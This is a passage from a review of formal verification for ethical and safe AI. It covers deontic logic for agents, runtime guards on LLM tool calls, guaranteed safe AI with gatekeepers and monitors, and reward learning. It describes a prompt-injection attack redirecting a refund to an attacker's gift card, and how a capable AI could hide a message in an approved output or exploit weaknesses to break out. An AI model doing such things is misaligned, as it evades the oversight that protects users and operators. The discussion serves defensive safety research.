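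The paper treats the norm as a non-negotiable demand from the design team, not as acceptable ethics, and changes the policy to fit it. A policy here consists of 64 numbers, which give the probability of each of four actions in each of 16 states. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each number would affect the chance of avoiding the playground and the expected utility. This gives one direction of change that improves avoidance and another that improves utility. One version of the algorithm always follows the average of the two directions. Another follows the first while the chance of avoidance is below 0.75 and the second while it is above.

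| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | near 0 | 142 |
| Average of both directions | near 1 | just under 110 |
| Alternating between them | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

Complying with the norm lowers the drone's expected utility by about 22 points, or 15%, and near-certain avoidance lowers it by roughly ten more. Designers can see this loss, which is harder when the norm is just another penalty in the reward function. But a threshold of 0.75 still lets the drone pass over the playground on one flight in four. The paper uses that threshold only for the experiment and recommends basing real ones on a risk analysis. In the alternating version, the probability keeps crossing the threshold in both directions, so someone has to check the drone's final policy.

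Another test used a conditional norm, which allows the drone to cross the playground if it first has its cargo inspected at a checkpoint. The best policy that visits the checkpoint has an expected utility below 40, far lower than that of a detour around the playground. This is because a policy in the model depends only on the current square. The drone can't remember that it has passed inspection, so it can't switch to the short route afterwards.

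### Duties after a slip

The logic handles contrary-to-duty norms better than standard deontic logic because it evaluates obligations at a moment. After a breach, the agent is at a new moment, with a new set of possible histories and a new best policy, so a duty to repair the damage doesn't conflict with the original duty.

To test this, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas put a high reward on the checkpoint, so that the drone ought to reach it on its next move with probability at least 0.7. They then forced the drone north, towards the playground, and found that its obligation was now to return to the start with probability at least 0.6 and try again.

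Strictly speaking, a drone that the wind blows north has not broken its duty, because it chose the action with a 0.7 chance of success, which is all the obligation required. The example shows what the drone ought to do after bad luck, and the same calculation would work after a bad choice. Either way, the duty to repair comes from the reward function, so an agent has no duty to make up for a harm that its reward function leaves out. The model also has to include what happens after the breach. The hospital model stops at "collision", so it can't express that the robot should then call for help.

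### Improving a policy without breaking the norm

In the drone example, "obligation" can thus mean either what follows from the drone's own rewards or what the design team demands. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) try to reconcile the two meanings by distinguishing an explicit reward function, which describes the mission, from an implicit one, which would lead an agent that maximised it to keep the norm. Nobody has written down the implicit function. To do so, a designer would need a criterion for which histories are best, and the obvious criterion is the logical statement of the norm that the designer started with. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this circularity and observe that it seems to make the implicit function unnecessary, which would contradict the basic premise of this family of logics that obligations derive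 from utilities.

In practice, the algorithm takes the norm as given and looks for the policy with the highest mission reward among those that satisfy it. It starts from a policy that satisfies the norm. At each state, it lists the actions that keep the probability of satisfying the norm at or above the threshold, and switches to the best of them if that raises expected utility. It stops when a whole round brings no change. The final policy provably satisfies the norm and cannot be improved by a switch at any single state without breaking the norm.

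The proof seems to have a gap. As printed, the algorithm tests an action by calculating the chance of satisfying the norm if the agent takes that action once and then returns to its current policy. But the new policy takes the action every time the agent is in that state. Suppose the hospital robot must eventually deliver a medicine with probability at least 0.9, and earns a point for each minute in its charging dock. Waiting one minute and then leaving still delivers the medicine with certainty, so "wait" passes the test and earns more. But a policy that chooses "wait" in the dock keeps the robot there forever, and the medicine is never delivered. Running a model checker on the final policy would catch this, and Makarova and Abbas did so in their experiments.

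An agent can satisfy its norm and still do poorly at its mission. One test model has only six states, so every policy can be listed and the best one found. For one norm, the best policy was worth 78.71, but the algorithm stopped at one worth 26.03. Occasional random switches help it avoid getting stuck in this way. For a stricter norm in the same model, the algorithm at its best setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

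### Agents with explicit beliefs and intentions

An alternative is to write the ethical priorities down separately from the reward and verify the program that applies them. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues did this in 2016 for agents built on the *belief-desire-intention* model, whose programs list what the agent believes, what it wants and which plans it has committed to. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their system, Ethan. A separate planner proposes plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects. An ethical policy for the situation ranks the plans by the principles they violate, and Ethan picks from the top of the ranking. Dennis and colleagues used model checking to show that Ethan selects a plan that violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse.

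This guarantee covers dilemmas in which every option is bad. It does not depend on a reward function, because people write the ranking directly. But it applies only to the options as labelled. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is running out of fuel, and its planner offers a landing on a road, labelled "endangers people", and one in a field, labelled "damages property". The agent chooses the field. If the planner has failed to detect walkers there, the aircraft may hit them even though the theorem is true. Dennis and colleagues kept the ethical choice in a separate program because the planner may use machine learning or other techniques that are hard to verify.

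*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) uses a model checker, Agent Java PathFinder, that examines all executions of the agent's actual program instead of a model of it. The proof therefore needs no separate model of the agent, but it still needs a model of the world.

The tool can also check the agent's reasons. *Model Checking AORTA* (Jensen, 2015) describes the tool's formal language, which adds operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions to temporal logic. A user can check, for example, whether an agent ever intends something that is not among its goals. Jensen extended the tool to agents that track their obligations. When Bob borrows a book, his agent records an obligation to return it by a deadline. If the deadline passes before the book is returned, the agent records a violation.

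If violations are recorded as facts, "whenever there is a violation, the agent eventually pays a fine" is an ordinary temporal formula, and Chisholm's contradiction does not arise. *Formal Raising* (2026) mentions a similar approach by Ghosh and Smith, who sort actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden and then use temporal logic and model checking. For many practical purposes, a verifier may need no deontic logic beyond such labels, but people must write the rules that assign them.

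### Language models as agents

A large language model has no readable list of beliefs and plans, so none of this carries over directly. But it can still be treated as a black box and asked what it would do. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) start from a Markov decision process and describe its first state to the language model in words. The language model names an action, and their tool works out which states can follow. The tool repeats this for each new state until it has covered every state the language model's actions can lead to. With those actions fixed, only chance determines which state comes next, and the model checker Storm calculates the exact probability of a violation.

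This kind of check has been tried on five small open models. In one task, the agent must cross a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice, and it slips two times out of three. Four of the models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional reinforcement learning agent. The fifth, a version of Mistral, had a probability of 0 because it could reach only four states. Any path across the lake passes through at least seven cells, so it could never get across.

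Current models would surely do better, but the proof would still hold only for one wording of the question, one fixed random seed and an agent that doesn't remember earlier steps. The method is also slow. One model took over four hours on the lake's 17 states, and on a simple stock-trading task it had not finished after five hours. The formulas were about water, fuel and bankruptcy, and none used deontic operators.

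Most of the recent work puts a formal check between the language model and its tools, and leaves the model itself unverified. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system for agents that act through *tool calls*, such as a request to look up an order or issue a refund. A developer writes rules like "identify the customer before opening an order". When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether it would break a rule, given everything that has happened so far. If it would, the model has to try again. This guarantees that each call that gets through keeps the record of events in line with the rules, regardless of the language model.

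In tests on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks. The guarantee implies 100% conformance, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as designed. They are not evidence that the rules are right. For example, one shop policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formula for this policy accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, a condition that alone would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card.

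Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) open *LEANGUARD* with an attack of this kind, in which text planted in a tool's output tells a shop's agent to bill the price difference to the attacker's gift card. Their system blocks the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed. The policy is a program in the proof assistant Lean, with rules about the present state and earlier events. They proved in Lean that the system allows a call only if it satisfies the policy's formal meaning. The agent therefore can't make a change that the policy forbids, provided the system has accurate information about the world and checks every call with consequences.

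Sankar and colleagues then measured how far the formal policy falls short of the written one. In simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, while guarded agents carried out none. They also had a language model read the conversations and look for breaches of the original English policy. It found breaches in 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 5.6% with it, or 6.5% when the guard also told the agent which rule it had broken. Some of the reported breaches are probably mistakes, since the judge was itself one of the models under test. But some real breaches are likely to remain, because the 45 formal rules cover only the part of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. An AI tool drafted the rules and people corrected them, so there is no proof that they match the English policy.

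Some systems leave the legal judgement to language models. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025), in *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*, define compliance with a Japanese privacy law formally, but use several copies of GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether a case meets the definition. The "verifier" is therefore a classifier, which judged 72% of 200 test cases correctly but does not prove compliance.

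Rules about the past also need a reliable record of it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded agent runs against five general obligations of the form "a risky action requires an earlier approval". The obligations raised an alarm in 70.1% of successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so every payment or deletion looked like a violation. The formulas were meant to separate approved actions from unapproved ones, but on these data they could only detect risky types of action.

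Blocking an agent's calls can enforce prohibitions, but it can't make the agent do anything. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy language that also includes positive duties, permissions, exemptions from duties and rules about which norm takes priority. For instance, an agent may install software on a company's machine if it then notifies the head of security. The system permits the installation, attaches a reminder to the result and starts a timer. If the agent has not sent the notice by the deadline, the system raises an alert. This is a working contrary-to-duty norm, but Joshi and colleagues demonstrate it only with examples and prove no theorem about the agent, which may ignore the reminder.

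## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a specification and a verifier

Agent-C and LEANGUARD check an agent's calls against rules about the calls themselves, such as who must confirm a refund. But much of what people care about happens after the call. Whether a hospital robot hurts someone depends on what happens in the corridor, so checking its plan beforehand requires a model of the corridor. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, but not what effects those outputs have.

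Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, is meant for systems whose failure could be catastrophic. They don't think tests can give enough confidence in such systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only until other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The paper's model for progress is bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. (Engineers also had a great many collapsed bridges to learn from.)

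### The definition

In the paper's definition, a system is guaranteed safe if a world model, a specification and a verifier together give it a quantitative safety guarantee, and if they meet these criteria:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier guarantees that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, and over-approximates these effects where feasible.

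No verifier can check whether the specification reflects society's view of risk, or whether the world model leaves anything out. The formal definition in the paper's appendix drops both requirements, so a system can qualify however poor its world model is. For example, the hospital robot would qualify even if someone had made up its collision figures.

When neither a proof nor a sound bound is available, the definition also allows the guarantee to be an estimate that would converge on a correct bound if the verifier had unlimited computing time.

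### Three scales

The paper ranks the ways of building each part by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
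| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law | Logic, with neural networks that supply some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Put together by AI from parts that people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
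| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | Search that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | Also a bound on what the search has not yet covered |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The hospital's world model is a small table of probabilities, which reaches level 3 if experts audit it. The specification is also at level 3 because it is hand-written and covers one limited property. The verifier is at level 10 because it consists of a pocket calculator and a line of arithmetic that anyone can follow.

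If the hospital instead wrote "be considerate to patients" and let a language model judge each plan, the specification would be at level 2. A formula that forbids collisions with people, combined with a neural network that decides what counts as a person, would be at level 4. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modeling the robot's own sensors strictly and the nurses more loosely.

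For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a verifier at level 8 or above. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI also includes levels 6 and 7, whose guarantees hold only in the limit. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, explains the weakness of such guarantees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. At any moment the search may have missed a whole region of possible failures, so the current estimate can't be trusted, although it becomes more trustworthy as the search continues. A hospital that has to decide by a fixed date whether to switch the robot on therefore needs at least level 8.

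The world-model scale also distinguishes a model that works well from one that can support a guarantee. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, but adding three springs to the model approximated it well enough for the robot to beat human players. A safety guarantee would also need a certified limit on how far the springs differ from the rubber, which nobody has.

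### From a proposal to an action

In use, the system's outputs pass through a *gatekeeper*, which lets an output affect the world only if the verifier approves it:

1. The AI system proposes an output, which may be a single action, a plan or a whole program.
2. The world model determines what could follow from it.
3. The specification determines which of these outcomes are acceptable, and with what probability.
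4. The verifier calculates whether the output stays within the limits, and issues a certificate if it does.
5. The gatekeeper releases the output if the certificate is valid.

Nobody has to understand the AI system. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, prefers a version in which the AI must supply a proof along with its solution, because checking a proof takes much less work than finding one.

A capable AI might still hide a message, or some harmful effect that the world model doesn't cover, in an output that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof, which shows that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. But few tasks have only one correct answer. The hospital's collision limit allows up to five short trips in a shift of 100, and about 79 million different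 timetables meet it, so the robot could encode a 26-bit message in its choice of timetable. Where requiring a unique solution is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can convey.

The rest of the architecture exists because the world model may be wrong. A monitor compares the system's observations with the model's predictions and takes control away from the AI if they diverge. Often the monitor can't just switch the AI off, because a self-driving car with no controller is more dangerous than one with a doubtful controller. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state.

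A backup also makes the proof easier. Ammann describes a design called the *black-box simplex architecture*, in which an advanced controller normally runs the system and a simpler, more cautious one stands by. Suppose the hospital robot's backup can only brake and park by the wall. Before each move, the gatekeeper checks that the backup could still stop the robot safely afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at once, which the previous check has already shown to be safe. Each check covers only the next few steps, but together they cover the whole shift, because "the backup can still stop in time" is an invariant, like the one in the hospital proof.

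This depends on a proof that the backup works from every state in which it might take over, and on there being a safe state to return to, such as being parked for a robot. An AI that designs molecules or advises a minister can't return to a safe state in this way, because it can't take back what it has already told people.

Limiting the time horizon reduces the work further. The operator approves the system for, say, one shift, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter horizon makes each proof easier, but the next one has to be ready sooner.

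### What someone would have to write down for DNA synthesis

The paper lists eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. One is a screening system for machines that make DNA to order. For each requested sequence, an AI must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

The specification would need a list of harms (the paper lists pathogens, toxic chemicals and other substances that damage health) and a number for the acceptable risk. It would also have to cover customers who order harmless fragments and join them at home. The paper includes a requirement to accept useful sequences, so a machine that refuses everything would fail. The world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease for any sequence a customer might send. The verifier would have to use that model to derive a bound on the risk.

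In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) used DNA synthesis as an example of over-claiming. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and says he likes formal verification. But he thinks proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

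He aimed this at an earlier proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, but Omohundro replied that they hadn't proposed what he described. They assumed that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences. The proof would show only that nobody, including a rogue AI, could make the machine produce anything else. Ammann defends a more ambitious version. She argues that one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by showing that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in.

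| | Paper of 2024 | Ammann | Omohundro |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How molecular structure relates to disease | How viral proteins interact with the surface of human cells | How the synthesis machine's software and hardware behave |
| Specification | Risk of harmful use stays below a limit | No virus made from the sequence can enter a human cell | The machine makes only sequences on the list |
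| Left to people | The limit and the list of harms | Harms other than viral infection | Which sequences are safe |

Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to the example in the 2024 paper but not to the list. It partly applies to Ammann's version, which is meant as an over-approximation. That version may reject some harmless sequences, such as useful gene therapies, but should never accept a virus that can infect people. To achieve this, the model has to include every way a virus can enter a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, for example, so a model of proteins alone would miss them. Ammann offers the scheme as an illustration and says it is too hard for current technology.

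The proof gets easier from left to right in the table because it covers less. Omohundro's machine is probably feasible, but the theorem doesn't cover biology. If the board puts a dangerous sequence on the list, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be correct.

### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro made a stronger claim than the 2024 paper in the title of their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety very probably has weaknesses, and that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit all of them. He concludes that any method that works against such systems must use formal proof.

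They want the proofs to extend to the hardware, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. Dalrymple and colleagues list devices this could produce, including AI chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time, or that someone can switch off remotely.

The argument is convincing for locks such as login systems, which have a definite job and attackers who will try every way in. But it doesn't show that proof is enough, because a proof excludes only the attacks that someone has modelled. Omohundro himself says that protection against physical attack requires a model of the device and of the adversary. The argument also doesn't show that proof is the *only* path, because it assumes an AI that is looking for weaknesses. If developers could reliably train AI systems that don't want to break out, unproved software would be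 much less dangerous. Whether they can is an open question, and an argument about software bugs doesn't settle it.

The 2024 paper, which both men co-wrote, is more modest. It recommends a portfolio of methods and mentions another possible route to a guarantee: extracting a readable policy from a neural network and proving properties of that policy.

Tegmark and Omohundro also disagree with Hatfield-Dodds about whether people need AI agents at all. In their view, an AI without goals of its own could solve anything people want solved by taking a formal problem and returning a solution with a proof. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable because someone will turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action is best, passes the answer to a robot and repeats. Omohundro accepts the danger and sees it as a reason to secure the infrastructure such agents could attack. That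 is a reasonable answer, but in giving it Omohundro drops the idea that tools alone will keep people safe.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds objects mainly to the architecture itself. In his view, presenting a world model, a specification and a verifier only moves the safety problem "around a bit", because he would still need to be convinced that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why we should or shouldn't expect it to.

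Defenders reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

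The hospital example shows how much depends on ε. Suppose the engineers think the model fails on at most one trip in 10,000. The probability that it holds for all of 100 trips is then 0.9999^100, or about 0.99. The engineers have to count the remaining 0.01 as possible collisions, on top of the 0.005 that the proof allows. The total is about 0.015, which is over the limit of 0.01. To meet the limit, they would have to show that the model fails on no more than about one trip in 20,000. A proof can't establish that figure, and they would need roughly 60,000 trips without a model failure to be 95% confident of it.

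They could have tested the robot directly with less effort. About 30,000 trips without a collision would show, with the same confidence, that the long route meets the limit. So for one simple robot with one policy, Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof is an indirect way to get this assurance. The proof becomes more worthwhile when the hospital updates the robot's software every month. Each update casts doubt on the old collision tests, but the model of the corridors remains as good as it was, and a new proof takes little work. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that much of the work on models and specifications can be reused for later systems, while thorough testing has to start again.

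Stating assumptions explicitly also helps even if they are false, because a regulator or a rival country can read them and object. The paper compares this with nuclear treaties, some of which were possible largely because each side could verify what the other was doing. Good threat models are written down too, but their writers can leave out steps, whereas a proof fails if it lacks an assumption it needs.

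Dalrymple and colleagues go too far when they infer that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure a property, then ensuring it is presumably impossible. People kept bridges standing for centuries without such models, through trial and error and large safety margins. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible wherever AI is dangerous. This shows at most that the AI has such a model. That model may be a black box at level 1, and it only has to be accurate about the AI's own plan, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong.

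In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds was blunter. He called the programme "vaporware" and the idea of useful sound over-approximations "risible". The worry behind this is that a model can be sound and useless. If the hospital's model lets a nurse step in front of the robot at any moment, however close it is, no moving robot can pass. If it excludes that, it is no longer an over-approximation. Whether there is a useful model in between depends on the domain. (Andrew Dickson, another critic, doubts that there is one for most physical systems.)

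He also said that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless. That is a mistake, or at least a disagreement about what "guarantee" means, because the monitor checks whether the premise about the world still holds, which the theorem doesn't establish.

His best point is that advocates discuss the approach's feasibility for well-understood, closed domains but its importance for advanced AI in general. Ammann largely accepts the limits. She thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaos doesn't dominate, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. The 2024 paper, however, included household robots and medical advice among its examples. Ammann hopes to regain generality by building many narrow systems, each with its own world model. That would be valuable, but the AI systems that worry people most are already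 in use as chatbots and general-purpose agents.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to build any of this is the Safeguarded AI programme, to which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, gave £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes the original aim as showing that advanced AI can do economically useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

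The work covered theory, machine learning and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, whose teams had to define a common formal language for world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. Other teams were to try out the resulting gatekeeper on problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine of these teams had funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

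ARIA cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that for a year AI had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The £18 million went to the software tools instead.

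ARIA then dropped the planned second phase on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It says it did this because AI progress had refuted a hypothesis behind the programme, that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only AI systems whose owners use it, so it offers little protection once anyone can run a dangerous model without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She decided to focus on making society more resilient to attack.

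These reasons do not include a failure of the world models, but the change moves the programme away from the question that divides the two sides. The "world" of a piece of software is mostly other software, whose behaviour engineers can describe exactly. Formal methods had already been used successfully on software. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds also supports verified software, but he doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

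By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Its programme page lists their aims and budgets but no measured guarantee for an AI system in use. The most concrete progress it describes on a physical application is in pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. This work is groundwork for a world model and gives an idea of how much labour even a narrow one takes.

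The cybersecurity projects should produce stronger evidence. ARIA's call for proposals required machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each verified system. If an attack succeeds by a route that the threat model covers, there is a fault in the proof, the verifier or the match between the code and its description. The theorem still holds if the attackers use a route that the threat model omits, but the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends needed more work.

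## The value model: does the specification say what people want?

A hospital robot that never leaves its charging dock can be proved to stay within its collision limit, but it is useless. The proof shows only that the robot is harmless, in the sense that it avoids a set of bad states. A proof of value alignment has to show that the robot does what people want, so the proof's value model must also distinguish better outcomes from worse ones.

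Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests writing a separate performance goal and treating the whole task as a *reach-avoid* problem. The robot must reach some states, such as "medicine delivered by noon", and avoid others, such as "collision". This excludes the motionless robot, but it treats all ways of reaching the goal alike. For example, the robot could deliver every medicine on time but wake half the ward. The hospital could keep adding clauses to the specification, or it could look for a value model that covers everything people care about. Nobody knows how to write such a model down, so researchers have tried to learn it from what people do.

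### What behaviour reveals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. They found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and used a rule of thumb to pick one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much uncertainty about the reward function remains even with unlimited data.

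Whether the specification matches what people want depends on how people choose. Suppose the robot watches a nurse who always takes the long route instead of the short one. If she always chooses what is best by her own reward function, the robot can't distinguish that function from any other that makes the same actions optimal. It can learn which route she prefers but not how strongly, because rewards of 1 for the long route and 0 for the short one fit her behaviour as well as 1,000 and 0, or 0 and −5.

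If she sometimes takes the worse route, the robot can learn more. A common model of such behaviour is *Boltzmann rationality*:

P(long) = e^(β × R(long)) / (e^(β × R(long)) + e^(β × R(short))),

where R is the reward and β measures how consistently she picks the better action. If β is 1 and she takes the long route on 88% of trips, its reward must be 2 points higher. The frequency of her mistakes shows how much she cares.

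Skalse and colleagues prove that even Boltzmann-rational behaviour can't reveal two kinds of change to the reward. *Potential shaping* adds a bonus when the person enters a state and takes it back, adjusted for the delay, when they leave. The bonus cancels out, so it doesn't affect behaviour. The other kind moves reward between an action's possible results but keeps the average the same. Suppose the medicine arrives on time on nine out of ten long trips. A reward of 1 point whether it is on time or late averages 1. A reward of 10 points for being on time and −80 for being late also averages 1, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1, so the nurse behaves the same way under both.

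This ambiguity is mostly harmless while nothing changes, because a robot that maximises either function in the same corridors will choose the same routes. But if building work makes the long route late half the time, the first function still gives it an average reward of 1, while the second gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 80 = −35. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that can depend on an action's result, as they do here. Wherever an action's transition probabilities in the new environment differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits all the old data can give that action any average reward. So a hospital can't safely reuse a learned reward function just because it fitted the old building. Observing people in several environments reduces the ambiguity.

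### Preferences of people who may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the nurse turns preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's habits and biases. The paper proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy.

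At least three explanations fit a nurse who always takes the long route:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| She picks the best action | Long is better |
| She picks the worst action | Short is better |
| She takes the long route whatever she wants | Both are equal |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all three predict the same behaviour. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a robot that chooses a route on her behalf could lose her 2 points. It can reduce the expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, but no lower. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

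Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Every explanation must contain enough information to generate the nurse's policy, so none can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. "She takes the long route whatever she wants" is hardly any longer than that description. A realistic account of her tiredness and habits is longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the realistic account produces one that is about as simple but attributes the opposite preferences to her. The argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and for any explanation, one can design a language in which it is short.

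They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, for example about what counts as a mistake, which it can't derive from observation. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share many of these assumptions. But a proof that relies on a learned reward function has to include them among its premises, and behavioural data alone can't confirm them. Asking the nurse what she wants doesn't remove the need for them. Her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

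### A model of the human that is almost right

Perhaps a designer can settle for a slightly inaccurate model of the human. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how large an error in the learned reward function can result. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Three of their theorems are discouraging:

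- **Errors in the observed policy.** Take any model of the human in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function. Two reward functions at a distance of almost 1 can then produce policies that are as similar as one likes.
- **Errors in the discount factor**, which determines how much less a later reward counts. If the learner's value is wrong by any amount, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is already very large.
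- **Errors in the transition probabilities.** The same is true if the learner has these wrong by any amount.

The standard models of human behaviour meet the conditions of the last two theorems, and Boltzmann rationality also meets those of the first.

A nurse who hardly cares which route she takes illustrates the first theorem. If her reward is 0.001 for the long route and 0 for the short one, and β is 1, she takes the long route 50.025% of the time. If the robot estimates that she takes it 49.975% of the time, it infers the opposite preference, and the distance is 1. The mistake lowers her reward by at most 0.001, but the measure ignores how strongly she cares.

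The discount factor can cause more trouble. Suppose the nurse chooses between walking through the ward and taking a service corridor, and the ward is worth 1 point more to her. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 per step. It can't exclude a reward function that adds 900 points when she enters the ward and subtracts 1,000 when she leaves one step later, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. If the correct factor is 0.91, the net effect is 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, so a robot that plans with this reward function and the correct factor will rate the ward 9 points below the corridor. Even a tiny error in the factor can make the result badly wrong if the bonus and penalty are large enough.

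A sensible learner would probably avoid such a strange reward function. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible reward functions could exclude the worst cases, as long as the set still contains the true reward function. Some errors are also harmless. For instance, a learner with the wrong value of β still ranks all policies correctly.

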